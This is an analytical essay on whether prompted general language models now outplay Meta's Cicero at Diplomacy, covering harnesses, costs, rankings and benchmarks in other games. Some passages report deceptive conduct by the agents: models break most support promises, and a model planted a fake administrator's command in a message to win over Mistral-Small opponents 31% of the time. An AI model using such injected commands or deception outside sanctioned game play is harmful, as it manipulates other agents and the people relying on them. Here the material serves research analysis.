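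To test smaller changes, the team replayed a single turn between 30 and 120 times with different prompts, which used about one-eightieth as much text as playing the same number of full games. Repeating the list of legal moves in a short summary helped, as did explaining support orders with 12 worked examples. Surprisingly, the explanation mostly improved ordinary moves and had little effect on how often support orders succeeded. Removing the record of earlier orders also helped, because the models tended to copy it.

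Only some of the stronger models needed coaching through prompts. According to Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025), aggressive prompts turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender", while Claude Sonnet 4 played well without them. A prompt that suits one model may not suit its successor, so whoever maintains a prompted agent may have to repeat some of the prompting work.

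### How much of the play comes from the harness

Duffy and colleagues used simpler prompts for their benchmark to see how the models play "out-of-the-box". But even those prompts include advice that an experienced player might give a beginner. They tell the model to expand aggressively, say that hold orders tend to be wasted, and explain how to take a province by ordering one unit to move there and the others to support it.

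The calculations of routes and possible supporters are a bigger help, since reading the map is part of the game. But the harness doesn't estimate who is winning, predict what the other powers will do or recommend a move. Meta needed the archive, the planner and months of expert help to do those things. Both approaches need a program that applies the rules, so that requirement doesn't favour either.

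General models may also struggle to work out what a set of orders will do, which Cicero's planner gets from its rules program. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes a test of this on 504 turns from recorded games. The models had to predict the next board under the orders a player gave and under altered ones, such as having every unit hold. Models with extra training for the task did much better when they could also see the other players' orders, but models working only from a prompt showed no comparable gain, even though the rules and the full set of orders determine the result.

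A harness could make up for this weakness by letting the model test orders on the game engine before submitting them. Duffy and colleagues' procedure doesn't do this. Adding the step would take little code, but it would make the system a bit more like Cicero.

### What the model had already read

Duffy and colleagues argue that Diplomacy resists memorisation because nobody can solve such an open-ended game by recalling training data. This is convincing for whole games, since positions diverge within a few turns and a remembered game is little help in predicting how a particular opponent will react to a particular lie.

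But players can learn a lot from reading without memorising any games. Strategy articles discuss which alliances suit each power, how the openings usually go and how to propose a deal. A model that has learned from these articles has an advantage over one given only the rules.

The training text may also include human negotiations. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) lists at least four studies of Diplomacy dialogue, the earliest from 2015. Any transcripts that researchers posted online could be in a model's training data, and so could the published examples of Cicero's messages. The messages that Meta licensed remain private, so other companies' models probably weren't trained on them. General models have therefore probably been trained on plenty of advice about Diplomacy but far fewer records that connect a conversation to the board and to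 the orders that followed.

Somebody who only wants a Diplomacy player can simply make use of the model's background knowledge of the game. That knowledge matters much more for the claim that general models can pick up any negotiation game from its rules, because most games have no such literature. The cleanest test would be to train the same large model with and without the Diplomacy text, but this would be extremely expensive. Trying the model on a new map is a cheaper but weaker test.

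### A different map and different rules

Chan (2026), in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 61 games on a map of China in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), where knowing the usual openings for Turkey or France doesn't help. Seven copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played the rival states. The map has 46 territories and 27 supply centres, and a state wins by holding 14 centres or by having the most after 20 rounds.

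Chan supplied a good deal by hand, but did not train the model on the map. Each agent had a persona based on historical and philosophical texts, and the rules for retreating and building units were simpler than usual. After each game, the agents wrote down lessons, and the software included up to eight of these in each agent's prompts in later games.

With a memory like this, an agent can start with no data about a map and then collect its own. The lessons seem to have affected play, though they did not necessarily improve it. As one series of games went on, the state of Chu became more likely to invade its neighbour Qin through a particular corridor, and the same happened in a second series.

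Chan tested whether giving one agent I Ching or Tarot readings would alter the course of the games, so the experiment had no human players or trained programs for comparison. It shows that a general model can play on an unfamiliar map, but provides little evidence of how well. In the games without readings, the agent playing Han held its units 44.3% of the time, which may have been sensible because Han was the smallest and weakest state. Its prompt also included a question about the greatest threat to its survival, which might make any player cautious.

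Chan links the holding to earlier findings that models trained on human feedback are passive in competitive games. Duffy and colleagues had tentatively suggested that the cause was a shortage of Diplomacy strategy in the training text. If Chan's explanation is right, training on more Diplomacy text wouldn't fix the problem, and blunt prompts like version 3 may be a sensible solution.

A model can use knowledge that its prompt leaves out. In six games of the same experiment, a configuration problem meant that the agent received only the number and line diagram of each I Ching hexagram. Claude filled in the missing names and meanings itself, correctly identifying number 18 as "Gu", or decay.

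In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) used Welfare Diplomacy, which changes the players' objective but not the map. Each winter, a power scores a point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of units, so a power with six centres and four units scores two points. The game has no single winner, and disarming can raise a power's score if it can trust its neighbours.

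Mohammed and colleagues had copies of Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, play all seven powers for four game years, negotiating in English, German, French or Arabic. The conversations evidently helped, since the powers achieved higher welfare with real messages than with random ones or none. But the researchers ran each set-up only five times, and they were studying machine translation, not how well the agents played.

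Cicero would have needed new training to enter either experiment. A prompted agent gets the map, the objective and the language to use as text. Someone still has to write that text and program the new rules, but the agent doesn't need any games to learn from.

### The price of a game

Duffy and colleagues paid $12.50 a game to test o3 in one seat, with Devstral-Small in the other six. Testing Mistral-Small in the same way cost 75 cents a game. If Devstral-Small cost about as much as Mistral-Small, o3's seat accounted for nearly $12 of the $12.50, and a game with o3 in all seven seats would have cost about $83. The games could run until the game year 1925, so a game as long as Cicero's would have cost less.

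AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. AIMultiple, a technology research site, compares launch prices by assuming three tokens of input for every token of output. The last column below is based on a guess that one player uses three million tokens in a game, because models differ greatly in how much they write before answering.

| Model | Launch price per million tokens (2026) | Cost of one seat for one game |
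|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $4.00 | $12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $4.00 | $12 |
| Kimi K3 | $6.00 | $18 |

By this guess, some 2026 models cost about as much per game as o3 did in 2025, while GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much. Cheap models can also get cheaper after launch. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6 Luna's predecessor by 80% in July 2026, according to the software company Akka.

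A fairer comparison holds the standard of play fixed. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. On game-based puzzles it fell 7- to 10-fold. If Diplomacy followed the trend for game-based puzzles, the cost of play at o3's level would have fallen from $12.50 in August 2025 to between 58 and 93 cents by December 2026.

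That estimate could easily be off severalfold, because costs fall at very different rates for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, fell only 3.23-fold a year. At that rate, the game would still cost about $2.60. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given ability falls fastest just after a model first achieves it, then more slowly.

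These prices don't show the cost of training the model separately, but that cost is spread across millions of users. If a model cost $1 billion to train and Diplomacy accounted for one-millionth of its use, Diplomacy's share would be $1,000. Cicero's dialogue model also started from general training on internet text, though on a much smaller scale. Subsidies are harder to account for. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies have been running at a loss, so some of the fall in prices may reflect investors' subsidies instead of better technology.

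### When a bespoke agent would pay for itself

The two kinds of agent break even when their total costs per game (*F*/*N* + *c*) are equal. The number of games this takes is

*N* = (cost of building the bespoke agent − cost of building the harness) ÷ (prompted agent's cost per game − bespoke agent's cost per game)

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate this exactly, so the following example rests on assumptions:

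- Building a new Cicero costs $5 million, enough to pay ten people $250,000 a year for two years, with nothing added for computing.
- Building a harness costs $200,000, or roughly three people for three months at the same salary.
- The two agents play equally well.
- Running costs stay the same throughout.

The first row uses $10 a game as Cicero's running cost. The other rows use lower costs for specialised agents, since newer hardware or slower games could make them cheaper to run.

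| Prompted agent, per game | Bespoke agent, per game | Games needed for the bespoke agent to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 (o3 in 2025) | $10 | 1.92 million |
| $12.50 (o3 in 2025) | $1 | About 417,000 |
| $0.80 (estimate for the same level in late 2026) | $1 | Never |
| $0.80 (estimate for the same level in late 2026) | $0.10 | About 6.9 million |

For comparison, Meta's whole archive contained about 125,000 games. The cost of building the bespoke agent is the least certain assumption. If a small team could build the agent for $1 million, the second case would need only about 70,000 games. That is conceivable for a popular website, but far more than a research project would normally play.

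For someone who wants to run the existing Cicero, only the running costs matter. At $10 a game, Cicero would cost more than ten times the late-2026 estimate for play at o3's level.

Prompted agents look cheapest when someone wants to play many versions of a game a few times each. Even at o3's 2025 price, building the harness and playing 1,000 games on each of five maps would cost $262,500, about a twentieth of the assumed cost of building a specialised agent for one map. That figure excludes the work of describing the four new maps.

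## Whether prompted models now play Diplomacy better than Cicero

The break-even figures assume that a prompted agent plays as well as Cicero, but nobody knows whether that is true. No one appears to have published a full-press match between Cicero and a 2026 frontier model. Indirect evidence is plentiful, but most of it comes from games against different opponents, so the results are hard to compare.

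### Why scores from different games don't combine

A single rating predicts most chess results fairly well, because a player who regularly beats strong opponents will nearly always beat weak ones too. A Diplomacy score depends much more on who the other six players are. The agent DipLLM, a general language model with extra Diplomacy training, is an example. The paper *DipLLM* reports the agent's average scores in four sets of no-press games, all under the sum-of-squares rule, where an equal share is 14.3%.

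| Opponents | DipLLM's average score |
|---|---|
| Six copies of Cicero | 16.7% |
| A mix of Cicero and older specialised agents | 23.0% |
| Six copies of DipNet, a network from 2019 that imitates human moves | 29.4% |
| A mix of OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 | 60.7% |

DipLLM was the same agent in every row. It scored nearly four times as much as o3-mini in the games they shared. Comparing o3-mini's 16.3% average in the games summarised in the last row with DipLLM's 16.7% against Cicero would therefore wrongly suggest that the two agents are equally good.

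Results depend on how opponents play as well as how strong they are. A talkative program could do well against the gullible imitation agents in Meta's simulated games but badly against suspicious people. For the same reason, an agent that beats a program that had beaten Cicero might still lose to Cicero.

### Cicero's record against people

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it played 40 blitz games and sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game. Its average score of 25.8% was 11.5 points above an equal share among the seven players, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%.

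Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The first ranking is less informative than it sounds because the 82 opponents filled 240 seats, averaging just under three games each. Somebody who won one game outright and lost every centre in another would average 50%, nearly double Cicero's score, so a few people could finish above Cicero through luck alone. The ranking of 19 players has the same problem to a lesser degree.

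Forty games also leave some doubt about how good Cicero was. If a player's score has a standard deviation of 25 points from game to game, the standard error over 40 games is 25/√40, or about 4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18% to 34%. (A standard deviation of 25 is plausible because a player who won one game in seven and scored nothing in the others would have one of 35, and draws reduce it.) Cicero was almost certainly better than its average opponent. But if another agent had scored 20% or 30% in the same league, nobody could have said confidently which of the two was stronger.

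### Better at tactics than at talking

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games to find out why Cicero wins. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, and most games ended after 14 movement turns. The researchers told everyone beforehand that a computer was playing, which Meta had not done.

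Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had an equal chance of winning, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that Cicero was stronger, though holding most of the seats accounts for some of its wins.

Comparing people with copies of Cicero that played the same power is more useful, because some powers are much easier to play than others.

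| Power | Average final centres, people | Average final centres, Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Averaged over the seven powers, Cicero finished with 6.0 centres and people with 3.3. The figures for individual powers are rough, since only five people played England and 14 played France. Every game had at least three copies of Cicero, so people were at a disadvantage if the copies cooperated more easily with each other than with people.

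Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much Cicero's messages contributed by having it play 180 games against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and four stayed silent. Depending on the game, the three sent Cicero's normal messages, only those about particular moves, or random messages from old games between other players. Messages about moves worked best, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), so the experiment found no measurable advantage over sending irrelevant messages when Cicero played itself. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

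People might react differently to nonsense, so the researchers also measured persuasion in the 24 games with human players. Before each round of negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give, and the software recorded Cicero's intents. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient then gave an order that the sender had suggested and the recipient had not originally planned.

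| Sender | Recipient | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

Human players were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when talking to other humans. The software that detected persuasion missed more than a quarter of the real successes, and about a fifth of those it reported were false, but these errors seem too small to explain a twofold gap. Prejudice against computers might explain some of it. People got better at spotting Cicero as a game went on, and they may have ignored its good suggestions because it was a machine.

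People distrusted Cicero more than they distrusted each other, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies but only 7.1% of the messages they received from other people. This suspicion seems to have been unfair. The software found a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of these detections were correct, so the exact rates mean little. But Cicero's lower rate fits the account of Markus Zijlstra, one of the Diplomacy experts who worked on Cicero, who says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it generally did not lie about what it was doing.

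People were less honest with Cicero than with each other. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, or about 5.3% of those they sent it, compared with 45 messages to people, or about 2.0%. (Wongkamjan and colleagues give 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both numbers by all the messages that people sent, which exaggerates the difference.)

A newer agent could improve on Cicero by giving better orders or by being more persuasive, and which matters more depends on the opponents. Being persuasive would probably help very little against six Ciceros. An agent that was highly persuasive but only moderately good at moving its units might lose to Cicero and still get better results than Cicero in games with people.

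### The closest thing to a match

DipLLM's no-press games against Cicero come closest to a direct test. The agent's starting point was Llama 3, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. For each turn, DipLLM chooses an order for one unit, adds that order to its prompt, and then chooses one for the next unit. In symbols, the probability of a full set of orders for *D* units is

π(*a*₁, …, *a*_D) = π(*a*₁) × π(*a*₂ | *a*₁) × … × π(*a*_D | *a*₁, …, *a*_D₋₁)

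where *a*₂ is the second unit's order and the bar means "given". The model only has to compare about 26 options at a time instead of trillions of combinations. It can still coordinate its units, because each choice takes the earlier ones into account.

The training games came from DipNet. At each position, a version of piKL searched for better orders than DipNet's, and Llama 3 learned to imitate the results, giving more weight to orders with higher expected scores. About 500 games were enough for it to play much better than DipNet. *DipLLM* reports using 1.5% as much data as Cicero, but this figure is estimated from the number of GPUs involved, because Bakhtin and colleagues published no comparable figure.

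DipLLM scored 16.7% against six Ciceros, which leaves an average of 13.9% for each Cicero. The opponent is given as DipNet in the paper's text but as Cicero in the heading of the results. Cicero is much more likely, since DipLLM scored 29.4% against six DipNets elsewhere. DipLLM's advantage over Cicero is small but unlikely to be luck, because the standard error is only 0.1 points.

In the main comparison, both agents gave orders without a planner, which saves time but removes one of Cicero's strengths. The researchers then gave the six Ciceros a planner with increasing numbers of search steps, and DipLLM still did better than an equal one-seventh share. It also took only 10–20% as long as Cicero per turn.

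These games show that Cicero's tactics are no longer the best available from a language model, but they had no messages, so they can't show how the two would compare in a normal game. Meta's specialist for games without messages was Diplodocus, also introduced in 2022, not Cicero. In Zijlstra's view, Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling" of the game. DipLLM's published tests don't include games against it, so a specialised agent may still be the strongest player without messages.

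The same experiments included versions of Llama 3 with no Diplomacy training, which are much closer to prompted agents. The scores below come from games against six DipNets.

| | Chooses all orders at once | Chooses one unit's order at a time |
|---|---|---|
| No Diplomacy training | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| Diplomacy training | 0.8% | 29.4% |

Changing how the model chose its orders added almost ten points without any training, which supports the idea that a good harness matters a great deal. Training added nearly 20 points. But the 9.9% reached without training is still below an equal share, and DipNet was the weakest of the specialised agents, averaging only 1.8% in the mixed games with Cicero.

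Llama 3 8B is a very small model, so its failure is weak evidence about large ones. The three larger models did better but were still far behind.

| Agent | Average score | Games won outright |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| o3-mini | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 1.8% |

DipLLM is only slightly better than Cicero, so Cicero would probably have beaten these models too. Combining results from different tables is risky, but a gap of more than 40 points leaves a lot of room for error.

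By December 2026 all three models were old. OpenAI released o3-mini about eight months after GPT-4o, and o3-mini scored more than four times as high. At that rate of improvement, a result from early 2025 is a poor guide to how well a current model would play.

DipLLM's training relied on piKL, the planning algorithm behind Cicero, and on DipNet, which had learned from a large collection of human games. DipLLM is therefore better evidence that a general model can learn from specialised tools than that it can replace them.

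### Rankings of prompted models

The main full-press ranking comes from Duffy and colleagues, who had each model play 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small. Their scoring rule is

game score = last year alive + supply centres + (1925 − year of victory, if the model wins)

The published scores appear to include one point for each year after 1900, so a model gets 25 points just for surviving until 1925. The last column of the table excludes those points, leaving mostly supply centres and a bonus for winning early.

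| Model | Game score | Score minus 25 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 16.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 14.5 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 4.4 |

France starts with three centres, so Gemma 3 barely grew, while o3 usually became a large power. The differences among the first five models are too small to rank them with confidence. But bigger models generally did better, and the scores correlated fairly well (*r* = 0.65) with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

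It is much less clear how o3 would do against Cicero. The tested model always played France, which was worth almost three more centres than Russia when Cicero played itself. Its opponents were all copies of a small model, so a high score shows only that a model can beat weak players from a good position. Cicero's league opponents had no such handicap, and Cicero had to play all the powers.

Another reason for doubt is that the models gave many illegal orders, while Cicero's planner considers only legal ones. Devstral-Small may often have failed to exploit these wasted orders, but a good opponent would exploit them more reliably.

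Messages also changed the ranking unexpectedly. When Duffy and colleagues repeated the test without them, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. In full-press games, the gap was 0.65 points and could easily have been luck. In those games, o3 stayed on unusually good terms with its neighbours, even when it was large. The researchers suspect that this made it reluctant to take their centres, which could keep a model from winning even if it is good at both tactics and diplomacy.

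Every also ran informal games in which different general models played against each other. These compare the models with each other more directly, but Cicero didn't play in them either.

### How the models negotiate

Better conversation is probably a general model's best chance of outplaying Cicero in games with people. Cicero's dialogue model is small, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found plenty of room for improvement in its dialogue. But there is little evidence that general models negotiate better.

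Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another checked them against the orders that followed. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. All four models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support another power or join an attack. They kept promises to stay neutral much more often, perhaps because those are easy to keep.

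Some of this may be incompetence, since a model can easily get a support order wrong. But a human ally left without support will be annoyed whatever the reason. These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, because that is a share of all messages, and most messages contain no promise.

In another of their experiments, a model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve relations with the other powers, which all started as its enemies and were played by copies of Mistral-Small. Lying won over an opponent 11% of the time. Inserting a fake administrator's command into a message worked 31% of the time, although it would be useless against a person. A model could climb a ranking based on games among language models by exploiting weaknesses like this, without learning anything that would help it against people.

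*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compares how models and people write. The researchers first used a language model to search about 4,000 human games for eight tactics. Players who used them tended to gain more centres that year. The link was strongest for discussing specific moves (*r* = 0.24), followed by building rapport (*r* = 0.20). Both correlations are weak, and even the stronger one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in centres gained.

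Eventual winners also used the tactics more than losers with the same number of centres did. This makes it less likely that winners had more to talk about because they were ahead, but it doesn't rule out that keen players both write more and plan better.

The researchers then took 1,000 moments from human negotiations and had three models, with between 8 and 24 billion parameters, write the next message. All three models' messages contained less reassurance than people's and less about the sender's thoughts and feelings. The largest model came closest to the human mix of tactics. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's answers, was furthest from it. Training on 18,420 messages from successful human play made the models more humanlike.

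The models didn't play any games in this study, so it doesn't show which would win. Writing like a person may not be necessary to win, since Cicero beat people who could usually tell it was an AI. All three models were also far smaller than the frontier models of 2026.

### Results from 2026

*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) tests a more recent frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Playing Austria, it typically finished with four supply centres, one more than Austria starts with, and its best result was seven. In 27% of its games it came close to elimination. COS-PLAY, an agent that builds a library of skills such as "defend" and "attack", also reached seven centres in its best game but never fell below three.

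Cicero averaged 7.9 centres as Austria in the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, about twice GPT-5.4's average. That doesn't show that Cicero plays Austria twice as well, because scores also depend on the opponents. For the same reason, o3-mini's score doesn't show that it is as good as DipLLM. People who played Austria in Cicero's games averaged only 1.0 centre, which reflects the strength of the three or more Ciceros around them as much as their own play. Still, GPT-5.4 was evidently not dominating the game with prompting alone, and it sometimes played very badly.

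*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers even less direct evidence. It examines how language-model agents' messages change as they train. It hypothesises, among other things, that the agents increasingly build alliances against shared enemies and offer specific concessions in return for specific commitments. If so, training on the game is teaching them to bargain much as people do.

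Whether current models play Diplomacy better than Cicero has not been tested. They may be able to beat it, as they have improved greatly since the tests of 2025. Patel found in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026) that they can now plan elaborate bluffs together in the social deduction game Blood on the Clocktower. They probably converse better than Cicero, since they are much larger than its dialogue model. It is harder to guess how their tactics compare, and tactics are Cicero's greatest strength.

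### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use one scoring rule, rotate the powers, and give both agents the same kind of opponents and the same time to negotiate. The hardest part would be playing enough games, because the result of a single game depends so much on luck.

The usual formula for comparing two averages is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ *d*²

Here *n* is the number of games each agent plays, σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score across games, and *d* is the true difference between the agents. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real difference. If σ is 25 points, the numbers are as follows.

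| True difference in average score | Games needed for each agent |
|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 1,568 |
| 5 points | 392 |
| 10 points | 98 |
| 20 points | 25 |

With 392 games, each agent would play each power 56 times. Cicero's 40 games against people were enough to distinguish it from an average player because the gap was 11.5 points, but they would be far too few to distinguish it from a rival of similar strength. With 20 games per agent, as in the ranking of prompted models, a test using sum-of-squares scores could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more.

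The cheapest version would use no human players. One prompted agent would play six Ciceros, and then one Cicero would play six copies of the prompted agent. Both halves are necessary because six copies of the same program may cooperate unusually well, putting any outsider at a disadvantage. Each half needs only 196 games to detect a 5-point difference from 14.3%, because the result is compared with a known value instead of a second average. Using the earlier estimates of about $10 per game for each Cicero and $12 for each prompted agent, the computing would cost roughly $30,000.

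Games with people are much more expensive. Suppose each agent plays 392 games with six people. That takes 4,704 human seats, which would cost about $330,000 at the $70 that Wongkamjan and colleagues paid. Putting both agents in the same games, with five people, would be more efficient. When seven equally good players share a fixed total, one player's gain comes partly at another's expense, and any two scores have a correlation of −1/6. The number of games required is then

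(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² × (1 + 1/6) ÷ *d*² ≈ 458

These games need 2,290 human seats, which would cost about $160,000, but the agents would affect each other's results. For example, Cicero might be an easy ally for the prompted agent to exploit, which would matter less in a game with only one of them. Running some games with both agents and some with only one would show whether this was happening.

A fair comparison would also need to control what the human players know about their opponents. When people knew a computer was playing, they lied more often to Cicero than to each other, and they may have been harder to persuade. Telling players that the game includes two programs, but not which powers the programs control, would treat both agents equally. Players might still recognise one program's style more easily than the other's.

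The team running the test should also choose the prompts and model version before the first game and keep them unchanged. Better prompts tripled Devstral-Small's wins as France, so if the team kept adjusting them between games, the results could reflect how long it kept trying. Ideally, the team would test two versions of the prompted agent, one with basic instructions and one with the best prompts it can write in a set amount of time. If only the second beats Cicero, prompting still works, but it takes some Diplomacy expertise.

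Five-minute turns might suit Cicero better than a large model that reasons at length before each message, so the prompted agent should at least handle its six conversations in parallel, as Cicero did. Some games should also have much longer turns, because Cicero's own record lacks such games.

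## Specialised programs against general models in other games

A match between Cicero and a frontier model would be expensive, especially if the other players were human. Researchers have already run much larger tests in other games, some of which also have strong specialised programs. The specialists are still well ahead in chess and StarCraft. General models are improving quickly at games that players win mainly by talking, but the benchmarks for those games test them only against each other.

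One possible explanation is that specialised programs keep their lead in games decided by exact calculation or speed, and become unnecessary in games decided by language and reading people. Diplomacy needs both calculation and conversation, so even if this is right, it doesn't settle whether a specialised program or a general model should win.

### Chess

A program first beat the world chess champion in 1997, and today's engines are far stronger than any human. The public leaderboard chessbenchllm estimates how well language models play by matching them against each other and against a few programs of known strength. On each turn, the model receives the position and the earlier moves as text and replies with one move. If the move is illegal, the model gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game.

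The ratings approximate those for slow games on the website Lichess. They work much like Elo ratings, in which a player who is *D* points ahead has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player with a 200-point rating lead is therefore expected to score about 76% of the available game points, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. In mid-November 2026 the leaderboard included these players, with each language model shown at its highest-rated setting.

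| Player | Released | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first try | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos (a chess engine) | – | 2357 | 64 | 100% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2178 | 18 | 99.7% | $3.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% | At least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% | About $2.09 |
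| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% | $0.04 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 27 | 99.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | −53 | 211 | 83.5% | $0.01 |

Gemini 4 Carbon plays roughly like a strong club player. It has played only 13 games, so its true rating could be anywhere from about 2040 to 2450, and it may be no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra is rated about 2,000 points above GPT-4o, which came out less than two years earlier. GPT-4o was rated below a program that picks legal moves at random, which is rated 400, probably in part because it lost games by making illegal moves.

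GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is an old model that writes out no reasoning, yet it outranks o3 at a small fraction of the price. Its training text may have included an unusually large number of chess games, in which case its rating reflects that training more than general ability.

Illegal moves no longer explain much of the gap between the best models and chess engines. At its error rate, Claude Fable 5.2 would attempt at least one illegal move in about half of all 40-move games, but a second try usually lets the game continue. Gemini 4 Carbon would do so in about one game in 13.

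Chess engines are much better than general models at choosing moves. Stockfish, a leading engine, evaluates millions of positions per second, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071.

Leela Chess Zero, another engine, uses a neural network to judge positions. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Bhaskar and colleagues rate this network at 2987. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be expected to score about 1% against an opponent that strong. The ratings are rough, since chessbenchllm rates GPT-5.6 Sol almost 500 points lower than Bhaskar and colleagues do. But the gap between Gemini and Leela is nearly 800 points, and the two sources give Gemini similar ratings.

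### StarCraft

In StarCraft: Brood War, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, so one player can keep moving while the other stops to think. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had general models play each other in 171 matches. GPT-6 Astra won all 18 games it played at its highest reasoning setting, which cost about $10.50 a game.

Swerdlow judged that none of the models played beyond a beginner's level, and that a beginner using one simple early attack would have beaten them all. Astra managed about 13 actions a minute. Grok 4.6 did much worse. In one 43-minute game it issued only six batches of commands and never produced a unit that could fight.

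Astra won 14 games at its low reasoning setting, 16 at medium and 18 at the highest, so the extra reasoning seems to have been worth the time. Besides thinking slowly, the models made basic strategic mistakes, such as sending units into a defended base one at a time. OpenAI's models often split the work among several subagents. These barely communicated, so the one controlling the army would attack with each new unit while the others were planning to build a larger force.

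A model can avoid the time pressure by writing a program to play for it. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models one hour each to write a StarCraft bot in C++. The models started with a bot that could only mine, the code of three demonstration bots, and existing software for simulating fights and analysing maps. They could play practice games and read reports on them, but had no internet access.

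Each model did this five times, and each finished bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents. The opponents were the demonstration bots and ten competitive bots written by people. GPT-6 Astra came first. The models in third to fifth place won between 37% and 39% of their games.

Astra won 7% of its games, or about 19 out of 270, against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The games used three small maps, and McPheeters considers real bot tournaments significantly harder. The 7% measures what a model can build in an hour, while the people who wrote the best bots presumably spent far longer on them. McPheeters noted in the earlier *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026) that the best models now benefit significantly from working for more than an hour, so a week's work might produce a very different result.

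### Games without a specialist

Patel used Blood on the Clocktower, a social deduction game with no board moves to calculate, as a benchmark. One player is secretly the Demon, which kills someone each night and whose evil helpers try to hide its identity. By day, everyone argues about whom to execute. The good players have special powers that give them information, some of it false, and they win if they execute the Demon in time.

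Patel ran 386 games, with one model playing the whole good team and another the whole evil team. The project cost about $20,000 in computing, or roughly $52 a game, including building the harness. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out seven months earlier. A gap of that size is equivalent to winning about 92% of games between the two.

In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. One of the Demon's helpers had a power that would keep working after death, so the helper suggested that the Demon accuse it. The village executed the helper, and a good player then used a power to confirm that the helper had been evil. This made the Demon look like an honest Investigator. It became the most trusted player, and evil won.

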